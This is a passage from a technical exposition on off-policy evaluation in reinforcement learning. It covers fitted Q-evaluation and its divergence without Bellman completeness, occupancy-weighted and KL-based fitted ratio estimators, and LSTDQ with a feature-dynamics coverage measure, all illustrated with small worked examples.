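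The regression again requires completeness, now of the ratio class. For any clipped ratio from the previous step, the class must contain the result of passing that ratio through the transitions and dividing by the data's next-state distribution. Unlike Bellman completeness, this condition depends on the data distribution as well as on the process and the policy. Huang and colleagues guarantee it by assuming that the process is low-rank and that $\psi$ is known in the factorization $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$, which has $d$ features. Any next-state distribution is then linear in $\psi$, so every regression target is a ratio of two linear functions of $\psi$. Their class consists of such ratios with a bounded maximum.

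Under these assumptions the errors add up over the steps instead of multiplying. To bring the total absolute error in $\bar d_t$ below $\epsilon$ at every step, the algorithm needs a number of trajectories of order

$$\frac{dH\big(\sum_tC_sC_a\big)^2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With the same thresholds at every step this grows like $H^3$, and doubling $C_a$ quadruples it. The guarantee holds for any log, however poor, because it compares the estimate with the clipped occupancy. The difference between the clipped and the true value is a separate error that more data from the same behaviour policy doesn't reduce unless one also raises the thresholds, and no threshold recovers a state or action that the behaviour policy never reaches.

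## Fitted iteration for values and for ratios

The min-max estimators search for a function that satisfies the Bellman equation or the flow equation. Another approach is to apply the operator $T$ repeatedly, which converges to $Q^\pi$ from any starting function. In a large state space we can't compute $Tf$ exactly, but $Tf$ is the best prediction of a logged quantity, so we can approximate it by regression.

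### Repeated regression on Bellman targets

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, named this method fitted Q-evaluation. They wanted to learn policies that satisfy side conditions, such as a simulated car staying in its lane, and their algorithm has to re-evaluate each new policy from the same log. The steps are:

1. Start with any function $f_0$ in the class $F$, for example zero.
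2. In round $k$, compute the target $r+\gamma f_{k-1}(s',\pi)$ for every record.
3. Fit $f_k\in F$ to these targets by least squares, with $(s,a)$ as input.
4. After $K$ rounds, return $J_{f_K}$ as the estimate of $J(\pi)$.

Each round is ordinary supervised learning with no inner maximisation, so any regression software can be used. In the three-state example, with all functions allowed, unlimited data and $f_0=0$, the estimates after rounds 1 to 5 are 0, 3/8, 3/8, 15/32 and 15/32. These are the expected rewards of the first one to five steps, and they approach 1/2.

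The guarantee assumes Bellman completeness. Every $Tf_{k-1}$ is then in $F$, each regression is well specified, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ all rounds satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f_k-Tf_{k-1})^2\big]\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}^2\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is the same rate as for the corrected squared Bellman error, but $f_k$ is now close to the look-ahead of the *previous* function. Jiang and Xie therefore treat the sequence of fits as one time-dependent value function for a process that stops after $K$ steps. Let $J_K(\pi)$ be the target policy's value in that process and $d_t^\pi$ its distribution over pairs at step $t$. With $f_0=0$, telescoping gives

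$$J_{f_K}-J_K(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{d_t^\pi}\big[f_{K-t}-Tf_{K-t-1}\big].$$

If no ratio $d_t^\pi/d^D$ exceeds $C$, it follows that

$$|J_{f_K}-J(\pi)|\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}}+\gamma^KV_{\max}.$$

The last term is the cost of stopping after $K$ rounds. At $\gamma=0.9$, 66 rounds reduce it to a thousandth of $V_{\max}$.

The data must now cover each $d_t^\pi$ separately, because a different regression's error applies at each step of the trajectory. In the example, the target policy is at $(x,a)$ with certainty at every even step, so $C=4$, whereas the largest occupancy ratio is 8/3. In general, $d_t^\pi$ is at most $d^\pi/((1-\gamma)\gamma^t)$, so a bound on the occupancy ratio still gives a guarantee, with an extra factor of at most $2/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, or about 6 at $\gamma=0.9$.

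Completeness is also harder to arrange here than with a separate critic class. When the true process belongs to a known finite set $M$, separate classes $F$ and $G$ can be built with only one application of each candidate's Bellman operator. Here $F$ must contain its own images under the Bellman operator. Jiang and Xie's construction adds the images of the current class and repeats this for about as many rounds as the effective horizon, so $\log|F|$ grows in proportion to that horizon.

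*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) points out that with completeness and coverage, single transitions are enough and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states. The paper starts from linear realizability and shows how to obtain completeness from it before running the regressions.

Without completeness, fitted Q-evaluation can converge to a wrong function with no sign of error. With the class $\{Q^\pi,\,Q^\pi+1\}$ at $\gamma=0.9$, on which the corrected squared loss also failed, an iteration that starts from the second function stays there. A function is a fixed point of fitted Q-evaluation exactly when it is the best fit to its own targets, which is also when the corrected squared loss with $G=F$ is zero. So error bounds for that loss apply to fitted Q-evaluation if it converges, which it may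 not, and *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) uses this connection to cover classes that aren't complete.

### The two-state counterexample

In 1996 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a counterexample with two states and no choices. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The class has a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so every candidate has the form $f=\theta\cdot(1,2)$. The true value function is zero, and the class contains it at $\theta=0$.

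Let half the records come from each state and let the log be unlimited. If the current coefficient is $\theta$, the target is $2\gamma\theta$ in both states, and the next coefficient minimises

$$(\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2+(2\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $5\theta'=6\gamma\theta$, so each round multiplies the coefficient by $6\gamma/5$. The iteration diverges for any $\gamma$ above 5/6. At $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is 1.08, and after 100 rounds the coefficient is about 2,200 times its starting value.

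Starting from zero avoids the problem only because the correct coefficient is zero. If the first state instead has a reward of −0.8 and the second a reward of 0.2, the true values at $\gamma=0.9$ are 1 and 2. Starting from zero, the coefficient after $k$ rounds is then $1-1.08^k$, which moves further from the correct value of 1 every round. This happens even though the example has no noise and the minimisation is exact. The corrected squared loss is zero only at the correct coefficient, so a method that solved for the fixed point directly would find it.

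The class isn't complete, since the look-ahead of $(1,2)$ is $(2\gamma,2\gamma)$, which is not a multiple of $(1,2)$. When $\theta$ rises by 1, the target rises by $2\gamma$ in both states, but the fitted value rises by 1 in the first state and by 2 in the second. The first state therefore pushes $\theta$ away from zero and the second pulls it back, so whether $\theta$ grows or shrinks depends on how often each state occurs in the log.

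Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, worked this out for any mixture of the two. If a share $p$ of the records comes from the first state, the factor is

$$\gamma\,\frac{4-2p}{4-3p},$$

and the iteration converges if $p<(4-4\gamma)/(3-2\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the first state may supply at most a third of the data, and at $\gamma=0.99$ less than 4%.

Asadi and colleagues also place fitted Q-evaluation at one end of a range of algorithms. Temporal-difference learning is at the other end, taking a single gradient step towards the current targets and then recomputing them. Deep reinforcement learning usually falls in between, taking many gradient steps towards targets computed from a frozen copy of the network. Smaller steps don't prevent the divergence here. With uniform data and $\gamma=0.9$, one gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies the coefficient by 1.02, so it grows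 more slowly but still without limit.

### Two operations, two norms

Each round applies the Bellman operator and then projects the result onto the class. Both operations are well behaved, but in different norms. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest absolute difference between two functions. Least squares onto a closed convex class doesn't increase distances in root mean square on the data. Neither operation has to respect the other's norm. Starting from $(1,2)$ in the two-state example at $\gamma=0.9$, one round looks like this:

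| Size of the function | Start: (1, 2) | After $T$: (1.8, 1.8) | After the fit: (1.08, 2.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 2 | 1.8 | 2.16 |
| Root mean square on the data | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.71 |

In the first row, the regression undoes the contraction. In the second row, the Bellman operator expands the function more than the regression shrinks it.

Completeness solves the problem by ensuring that the projection changes nothing, apart from sampling error. Another solution is to find a norm in which $T$ contracts and the projection does not expand distances. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found one for data that follow the target policy's long-run distribution, where $T$ contracts by a factor of $\gamma$. This holds because the next value $f(s',\pi)$ is averaged over possible next states, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and one more step leaves the long-run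 distribution unchanged. With off-policy data, a step under the target policy can move probability to states that are rare in the log. In the two-state example, it moves all the probability to the second state, which makes up only half the data, so $T$ can expand root-mean-square distances by a factor of up to $\sqrt2\cdot0.9\approx1.27$.

### Weighting the regression by occupancy

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, keep the targets and the class and change only the weight of each record in the regression. Choose a second discount factor $\beta$. Start from a state drawn from the data, follow the target policy, and let $d_\beta$ be the discounted occupancy under $\beta$. With $w_\beta=d_\beta/d^D$, each round becomes

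$$f_k=\arg\min_{g\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_\beta(s_i,a_i)\big(g(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma f_{k-1}(s'_i,\pi)\big)^2.$$

With unlimited data, this is a projection in root mean square under $d_\beta$. To see that $T$ contracts in the same norm, write $d_\beta^+$ for the distribution one step later under the target policy. By the definition of a discounted occupancy,

$$d_\beta=(1-\beta)\,\xi+\beta\,d_\beta^+,$$

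where $\xi$ is the starting distribution. Hence $d_\beta^+$ is at most $d_\beta/\beta$ everywhere. For two functions with difference $h=f-g$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta}\big[(Tf-Tg)^2\big]\le\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta^+}[h^2]\le\frac{\gamma^2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta}[h^2].$$

So $T$ contracts by a factor of $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, which is below 1 if $\beta>\gamma^2$. The default is $\beta=\gamma$, which gives a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$. The argument works for any starting distribution $\xi$. Van der Laan and Kallus use the distribution of states in the data, because coverage then holds if the behaviour policy takes the target policy's actions often enough.

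In the two-state example with $\beta=0.9$, the first state's occupancy is $(1-0.9)\cdot\tfrac12=0.05$ and the second's is 0.95. Each record from the first state gets weight 0.1 and each from the second gets 1.9. The factor per round falls from 1.08 to

$$0.9\cdot\frac{4-2(0.05)}{4-3(0.05)}\approx0.912,$$

a bit better than the guaranteed $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$. Under these weights the root mean square of $(1,2)$ is 1.96. It falls to 1.80 after the Bellman operator and to 1.79 after the fit, so neither operation undoes the other.

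The weights have a second moment of 1.81, so the weighted regression is roughly as precise as an unweighted one with 55% of the records. A larger $\beta$ gives faster contraction but usually more uneven weights.

The weights $w_\beta$ generally differ from the occupancy ratio $w^\pi$ because $d_\beta$ starts from the data's states. In the three-state example with $\beta=\tfrac12$, $w_\beta$ is 2 at $(x,a)$, 0 at $(x,b)$, 5/4 at $u$ and 3/4 at $v$, whereas $w^\pi$ is 8/3, 0, 1 and 1/3, in the same order. The pair $(x,b)$ has zero weight in the regression, which is harmless because the value at $(x,b)$ never enters a target.

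Convexity of the class matters as much as the weights. With the class $\{Q^\pi,\,Q^\pi+1\}$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the iteration stays stuck at $Q^\pi+1$ under any weighting, because the look-ahead $Q^\pi+0.9$ is closer to $Q^\pi+1$ than to $Q^\pi$ at every pair. If we add all the functions in between, the iteration moves from $Q^\pi+1$ to $Q^\pi+0.9$, then to $Q^\pi+0.81$, and converges to $Q^\pi$. Linear functions and standard smoothness classes are convex, but the class of neural networks of a fixed size is not, so the theory does not cover the most common choice in practice.

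### What the error consists of

Van der Laan and Kallus bound the root mean squared difference under $d_\beta$ between the final fit and $Q^\pi$ by a sum of four errors.

The error from stopping after $K$ rounds shrinks by a factor of $(1+\gamma/\sqrt\beta)/2$ per round. The approximation error is at most the distance from $Q^\pi$ to the class, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta)$. With $\beta=\gamma$, that multiplier is about 19 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 199 at $\gamma=0.99$. This bound does not depend on completeness. The fixed point of the ordinary unweighted method, by contrast, can be arbitrarily bad even when some function in the class is very close to $Q^\pi$.

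The sampling error is of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms, for classes of fixed dimension, and of order $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ for functions of $d$ variables with $s$ bounded derivatives. The error also grows with the square root of the largest weight, so it still depends on how well the logged data cover the target policy.

The last error comes from having to estimate the weights, and it depends on the product

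$$\Big(\frac{\hat w_\beta}{w_\beta}-1\Big)\cdot\big(Tf-\text{projection of }Tf\big).$$

Wrong weights matter only where the class can't represent the look-ahead. If the class is complete, the second factor is zero and any reasonable weights work, including the constant weights of ordinary fitted Q-evaluation. Otherwise, constant weights leave an error that more data can't remove, because the mismatch between $d_\beta$ and the data stays the same, whereas estimated weights can improve as the log grows.

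Realizability also helps, because at $f=Q^\pi$ the look-ahead is $Q^\pi$ itself, so the second factor vanishes at the solution and is small nearby. For a realizable smoothness class, a relative weight error $\varepsilon$ then contributes an error of order $\varepsilon^{1+2s/d}$. With two variables and two derivatives this is $\varepsilon^3$, so rough weights may be good enough. Taking $\varepsilon^3$ literally would be optimistic, though, because the constants depend on how large the weights can get and on whether the functions in $F$ can still be distinguished under the estimated weights.

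All of this requires an estimate of $w_\beta$. The min-max ratio estimators can supply one, but they need a critic class, and they can recover the ratio itself only if that class is rich enough to rule out every wrong candidate. Using them would therefore replace one completeness assumption with another.

### Iterating on the ratio

Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate the ratio by fitted iteration too. The recursion comes from the flow equation. Let $w$ be any non-negative weight function with mean 1 under the data, so that $w\,d^D$ is a probability distribution over pairs. With probability $1-\gamma$, restart from the initial distribution. Otherwise, draw a pair from $w\,d^D$ and move one step under the target policy. Dividing the resulting distribution by $d^D$ gives a new weight function,

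$$(T^\dagger w)(s',a')=\frac{\pi(a'\mid s')\big[(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s,a)\,d^D(s,a)\big]}{d^D(s',a')}.$$

This $T^\dagger$ is the adjoint Bellman operator, and its only fixed point is $w^\pi$. In the three-state example, it turns constant weights into 3, 0, 1/2 and 1/2 on $(x,a)$, $(x,b)$, $u$ and $v$. A second application gives 5/2, 0, 9/8 and 3/8, close to the true weights of 8/3, 0, 1 and 1/3.

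In a large state space we can't compute $T^\dagger w$ at a given pair, for the same reason that made the flow equation hard to use directly. We can, however, average any function $h$ over the new distribution. That average is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[h]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\,h(s',\pi)\big],$$

which needs only starting states and logged transitions. Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation chooses a loss that depends on $T^\dagger w$ only through such averages.

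The candidates have the form $w_h=e^h/\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[e^h]$, with $h$ from a class $\mathcal H$ of log-ratios, so they are positive and have mean 1. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weighted distributions,

$$D(w\,\|\,v)=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Big[w\log\frac{w}{v}\Big].$$

Expanding $D(T^\dagger w\,\|\,w_h)$ and dropping the part that doesn't involve $h$ leaves the log of the normalising constant minus the average of $h$ under the new distribution. The next weight function therefore comes from minimising

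$$\log\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[e^{h(s,a)}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[h]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\,h(s',\pi)\big]$$

over $h\in\mathcal H$. On a log, sample averages replace the expectations. The procedure starts from $w=1$ and repeats the minimisation $K$ times. It has no critic, and it needs neither rewards nor the behaviour policy's probabilities. The loss is convex in $h$, so if the log-ratio is linear in known features, each round is a convex problem in the coefficients.

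### Why realizability of the ratio is enough

The operator $T^\dagger$ contracts the divergence by $\gamma$, and the proof takes two lines. Applying $T^\dagger$ to $w$ and to $v$ mixes each moved distribution with the *same* restart distribution, in proportions $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. The divergence is convex, so the identical parts contribute nothing and

$$D(T^\dagger w\,\|\,T^\dagger v)\le\gamma\,D\big(\text{moved }w\,\big\|\,\text{moved }v\big).$$

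The second line is the data-processing inequality. Sending two distributions through the same random transitions can't make them easier to tell apart, so the right side is at most $\gamma\,D(w\,\|\,v)$.

The projection uses the same divergence. If $\mathcal H$ is convex and $w^\pi$ is one of the candidates, the projection $w_{\text{next}}$ of $T^\dagger w$ satisfies a version of Pythagoras' theorem,

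$$D(T^\dagger w\,\|\,w^\pi)\ge D(T^\dagger w\,\|\,w_{\text{next}})+D(w_{\text{next}}\,\|\,w^\pi).$$

Dropping the first term on the right and using $w^\pi=T^\dagger w^\pi$ gives

$$D(w_{\text{next}}\,\|\,w^\pi)\le D(T^\dagger w\,\|\,T^\dagger w^\pi)\le\gamma\,D(w\,\|\,w^\pi).$$

Nothing in this argument requires $T^\dagger w$ to be in the class. It may be far outside, as long as the class contains $w^\pi$.

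Fitted Q-evaluation has an analogue of the Pythagorean step, since least squares onto a convex class also brings the function closer to every member of the class, including $Q^\pi$. But this holds in a norm that depends on the data, and $T$ may have increased the distance in that norm. The divergence between $w\,d^D$ and $v\,d^D$ avoids this problem because $d^D$ cancels in the ratio inside the logarithm. Other divergences in the same family also contract, but van der Laan and Kallus chose this one because its projection reduces to a loss without an inner maximisation. Huang and colleagues' regression for clipped ratios uses squared error instead, and its guarantee needs a complete ratio class.

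The three-state example can show the difference once we drop the records at $(x,b)$. The true ratio there is zero, which no candidate of the form $e^h$ can equal, and the starting point $w=1$ has infinite divergence from $w^\pi$. We can drop these records because the target policy is known never to take $b$. The remaining data are uniform over $(x,a)$, $u$ and $v$, and the true ratios become 2, 3/4 and 1/4.

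Now take the one-parameter class of weights proportional to $(2^\theta,\,(3/4)^\theta,\,(1/4)^\theta)$. It contains the true ratio at $\theta=1$ and constant weights at $\theta=0$. It isn't closed under $T^\dagger$, which turns constant weights into 5/2, 3/8 and 1/8, and no $\theta$ produces those. With unlimited data, the iteration goes as follows:

| Round | $\theta$ | Divergence from $w^\pi$ | Estimate of $J(\pi)$ |
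|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.327 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.062 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.0096 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.0017 | 0.474 |

The parameter overshoots because the process alternates between $x$ and the other two states. The divergence still falls by a factor of at least five with each iteration, more than the guaranteed factor of two.

### The finite-sample bound and its price

For $n$ independent transitions and $n$ separate starting states, van der Laan and Kallus prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

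$$D(\hat w_K\,\|\,w^\pi)\lesssim\Big(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big)^K D(1\,\|\,w^\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\log^2 n}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(r_n^2+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big).$$

For the fitted weights, $D$ includes a small correction because their mean is exactly 1 only on the log. $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the smallest divergence of any candidate from the true ratio, and $r_n^2$ measures the complexity of the class. $r_n^2$ is of order $d\log n/n$ for log-ratios linear in $d$ features, and $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ for smooth functions of $d$ variables. Every round reuses the whole log. With 10,000 records and $\gamma=0.9$, about 180 rounds are enough to make the first term negligible.

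The value error is proportional to the square root of the divergence. For linear log-ratios, the sampling part of the error in $J(\pi)$ is of order $V_{\max}/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of features. Fitted Q-evaluation under completeness has the same dependence on sample size and horizon. The approximation part is of order $V_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}/(1-\gamma)}$, which grows more slowly with the horizon than the corresponding term for an incomplete value class.

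When fitted Q-evaluation uses the fitted ratio as its regression weight, the estimates of the ratio and $Q^\pi$ both converge to the truth if one convex class contains $Q^\pi$, another contains the log-ratio, and the logged data have good coverage. Some assumption beyond a realizable value class and bounded ratios is necessary, as Foster and colleagues showed in 2021. Minimax Q-function learning also relies on both functions being realizable, but it guarantees an accurate estimate only of $J(\pi)$, not of $Q^\pi$.

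I'd call the assumptions different in kind rather than weak.

The proof assumes that the log-ratios stay within a fixed distance $R$ of their mean, and its constant grows like an unspecified power of $e^{2R}$. If the ratios run from 0.01 to 100, $e^{2R}$ is at least 10,000, so the bound describes how the error scales but can't be used to calculate how many records to collect.

The true ratio must also be positive wherever the log has data, and it must not be close to zero too often. Dropping the records at $(x,b)$ was easy because the target policy's action probabilities are known. States that the target policy never reaches are harder to recognise, because reaching them depends on the unknown transitions. With continuous actions and a nearly deterministic target policy, almost every logged action has a ratio near zero and a few have very large ratios. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge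 that the ratio may then be harder to estimate than the value function.

Both analyses also assume that every round finds the exact minimiser over a convex class. With neural networks, each round would instead take some number of gradient steps, which adds an optimisation error that the bounds leave out. Asadi and colleagues prove convergence for any fixed number of gradient steps per round. Their result covers a family of models that includes linear functions with squared loss, but it requires the fit to respond more strongly to its own parameters than to those used to compute the targets. The two-state example with uniform data violates that condition.

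### Stopping at the edge of the data

If the target policy visits pairs that the log lacks, $T^\dagger w$ puts probability where $d^D$ is zero, and the ratio doesn't exist. The coverage-stopped version of the method discards that probability in every round. What remains in the limit is the occupancy the target policy accumulates before it first reaches an uncovered pair. Its total mass is

$$m=1-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^\tau],$$

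where $\tau$ is the step at which this first happens, and $\gamma^\tau$ counts as zero if it never does.

Let $J_{\text{cov}}$ be the expected discounted reward collected before that step. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

$$J_{\text{cov}}\le J(\pi)\le J_{\text{cov}}+(1-m)\,V_{\max}.$$

Suppose we delete every record that starts in $v$ from the three-state log. The target policy first reaches $v$ at step 1 with probability 1/4, at step 3 with probability 3/16, and so on, which gives $1-m=2/13$. The reward collected before then is $J_{\text{cov}}=6/13$. So $J(\pi)$ lies between 0.46 and 0.77, and the true value of 0.5 is near the lower end because the reward in $v$ is zero. If the behaviour policy never takes $a$, the process stops at step 0 and the interval runs from 0 to $V_{\max}=2$.

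To estimate this from a log, each round first fits a classifier that decides which pairs to keep. Logged pairs, with weight $\tau_u$, form one class, and starting pairs and weighted successor pairs form the other. The ideal classifier keeps a pair if its new ratio is below $\tau_u$ and rejects it if the ratio is higher or the log has no such pair. The round then fits the log-ratio as before, capping the ratio at $\tau_u$ where data are sparse. The average of the fitted weights over the log estimates $m$, so a user can see how much of the target policy's occupancy is missing.

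Huang and colleagues clip the occupancy at fixed thresholds, which leaves a bias that more data doesn't remove. Here $\tau_u$ grows with $\log n$, so the bias from capping disappears as $n$ grows if the coverage-stopped ratio has light enough tails, but the bias from missing pairs remains.

The classifier brings back a form of the completeness requirement. The ratio class still only needs to contain the final ratio, but the classifier class has to approximate the ideal keep-or-reject rule for every candidate ratio the iteration might produce. The classifier class also can't be too rich. With continuous states, a flexible enough classifier could perfectly separate the logged pairs from the successor pairs even when coverage is complete, and would then reject everything the target policy does.

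The convergence rate depends on how often the new ratio falls close to the threshold, where the keep-or-reject decision is hardest. If the share of data within a distance $\epsilon$ of the threshold is proportional to $\epsilon$, the average absolute error of the fitted ratio shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ for classes of fixed dimension, up to logarithmic factors. The rate approaches $n^{-1/2}$ as data near the threshold become rarer.

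## Linear features, where the estimators coincide

In the two-state counterexample, fitted Q-evaluation moved away from the correct coefficient in every round. Linear functions don't require iteration, because the fixed point solves a small system of equations.

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a vector of $d$ known features and $F$ the class of all functions $\phi^\top\theta$. Write $\phi'$ for $\phi(s',\pi)$, the next state's features averaged over the target policy's actions. If $F$ contains $Q^\pi=\phi^\top\theta^\star$, the residual $\phi^\top\theta^\star-r-\gamma\phi'^\top\theta^\star$ has mean zero at every logged pair. Multiplying it by $\phi(s,a)$ and averaging over the data gives

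$$A\theta^\star=b,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[\phi(\phi-\gamma\phi')^\top\big],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi\,r].$$

LSTDQ (least-squares temporal differences for Q-functions) replaces both averages with averages over the log, solves $\hat A\hat\theta=\hat b$, and returns $\phi_0^\top\hat\theta$, where $\phi_0=\mathbb{E}_0[\phi]$ is the average starting feature vector. Bradtke and Barto published a version for state values in 1996, and Lagoudakis and Parr extended it to state-action pairs in 2003.

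In the two-state example, with rewards of −0.8 and 0.2, $\gamma=0.9$ and uniform data, $A$ and $b$ are both −0.2, so the solution is $\theta=1$, the correct coefficient.

The system has a solution whenever $\hat A$ is invertible, even if $Q^\pi$ is not in the class, so LSTDQ can return an estimate without any sign that the features are wrong. In the three-state example, a single feature that is 1 at both $x$ pairs and 0 at $u$ and $v$ gives $A=\tfrac12$. It also gives $b=0$, because the only reward comes where the feature is zero. The equation then holds exactly at $\theta=0$, so the estimate is 0 instead of 1/2.

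### One answer from several objectives

The estimators in the earlier sections lead to the same linear system when their function classes are linear in the same features. Let $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi\phi^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the features and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi\phi'^\top]$ the cross-moment matrix, so that $A=\Sigma-\gamma\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}$.

For the corrected squared error, the second function is the least-squares fit to the targets $r+\gamma\phi'^\top\theta$, with coefficients $\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat b+\gamma\hat\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}}\theta)$. Subtracting its loss from the candidate's leaves the mean squared distance between the two functions on the log,

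$$(\hat A\theta-\hat b)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat A\theta-\hat b),$$

which is zero exactly when $\hat A\theta=\hat b$.

Minimax Q-function learning with weights $w=\phi^\top\beta$ has the objective $\hat L(w,f)=\beta^\top(\hat A\theta-\hat b)$. Its maximum over $\beta$ is zero only if $\hat A\theta=\hat b$, which is the same equation.

Minimax weight learning gets there from the other side. With $w=\phi^\top\alpha$ and critics $f=\phi^\top\beta$, the violation of the balance condition is

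$$\hat B(w,f)=\big((1-\gamma)\phi_0-\hat A^\top\alpha\big)^\top\beta,$$

so the solution is $\hat\alpha=(1-\gamma)\hat A^{-\top}\phi_0$. The weighted average reward, divided by $1-\gamma$, is $\hat\alpha^\top\hat b/(1-\gamma)=\phi_0^\top\hat A^{-1}\hat b$. This is the LSTDQ estimate again, although the method never fits a value function. Uehara and colleagues derived both min-max reductions, and also showed that the state-ratio method of Liu and colleagues becomes an off-policy version of LSTD.

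Fitted Q-evaluation gives the same answer when it converges, because its fixed points are the zeros of the corrected squared loss.

Since all of these estimators compute the same number with linear features, a proof for any one of them covers the rest. The guarantee for the corrected squared error required completeness, and those for the min-max methods required an assumption about the occupancy ratio. Here we can look for whichever proof needs the weakest assumptions and apply it to all of them.

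### Noise in the regressor

LSTDQ is similar to, but not quite, a regression of rewards on the differences $X=\phi-\gamma\phi'$. The expected reward at a state-action pair is exactly linear in the *expected* difference, with coefficients $\theta^\star$. The log contains only one realisation of $X$, which differs from its expectation because the next state is random. This is an errors-in-variables problem, in which ordinary regression on the noisy regressor gives biased coefficients.

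We can see the bias in the three-state example by using a single feature equal to $Q^\pi$ itself, so that the correct coefficient is 1. Regressing $r$ on $X$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Xr]}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}=\frac{1/4}{35/128}=\frac{32}{35}\approx0.914,$$

and an estimate of $J(\pi)$ of 0.457. This regression minimises the one-sample squared Bellman loss, so the bias is the familiar one from double sampling.

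LSTDQ multiplies by $\phi(s,a)$ instead of $X$. The logged pair is the instrument, as in minimax Q-function learning, so the noise in $X$ averages out. The coefficient becomes $\mathbb{E}[\phi r]/\mathbb{E}[\phi X]$, which is 1 in the example because both averages are 5/16. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) start from this interpretation and use tools for analysing instrumental variables to bound LSTDQ's error.

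### Measuring coverage

Since the method inverts $A$, the natural measure of difficulty is $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$, the inverse of the smallest singular value. Earlier analyses used it, and it yields valid error bounds, but it has serious faults as a measure of coverage.

The measure $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ depends on the scale of the features. The example with the single feature $Q^\pi$ has $A=\tfrac5{16}$, so the measure is 3.2. Multiplying the feature by 10 multiplies $A$ by 100 and reduces the measure to 0.032, while every estimate stays the same.

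The measure $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ also does not depend on where the process starts. Suppose a process has two unrelated parts, each with its own feature, and always starts in the second. If the first part makes $A$ nearly singular, $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is huge, although nothing in the first part affects $J(\pi)$. Amortila and colleagues also point out that the measure has no known interpretation for general off-policy data and does not reduce to the established coverage numbers in special cases.

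They replace it with what they call feature-dynamics coverage,

$$C_\phi=(1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\phi_0.$$

Rescaling the features, or mixing them by any invertible matrix, leaves $C_\phi$ unchanged. In the example with one feature, $\phi_0=\tfrac12$ and $\Sigma=\tfrac{31}{64}$, so

$$C_\phi=\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{256}{25}\cdot\tfrac{31}{64}=0.31.$$

The quantity comes out of a short calculation. The error of the estimate is

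$$\phi_0^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)=\phi_0^\top\hat A^{-1}(\hat b-\hat A\theta^\star),$$

and the vector in brackets is the average of $\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\varepsilon_i$ over the log, where $\varepsilon_i=r_i+\gamma Q^\pi(s'_i,\pi)-Q^\pi(s_i,a_i)$ has mean zero given the pair. Inserting $\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$ between the two factors and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates coverage from noise. The first factor has length $\sqrt{\hat C_\phi}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\hat C_\phi$ is the same formula with averages over the log. The second is at most of order $V_{\max}\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then,

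$$|\hat J-J(\pi)|\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\hat C_\phi\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}.$$

This bound has no hidden lower-order terms and no minimum sample size. If $\hat A$ is singular, $\hat C_\phi$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. An analyst can compute $\hat C_\phi$ from the log, unlike the coverage numbers $C_\infty$ and $C_2$, which require the unknown occupancy. However, a small value doesn't imply realizability. The wrong feature at the start of this section has $C_\phi = 0.5$.

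The second bound uses the exact $C_\phi$ and drops the number of features from the leading term:

$$|\hat J-J(\pi)|\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+o(n^{-1/2}).$$

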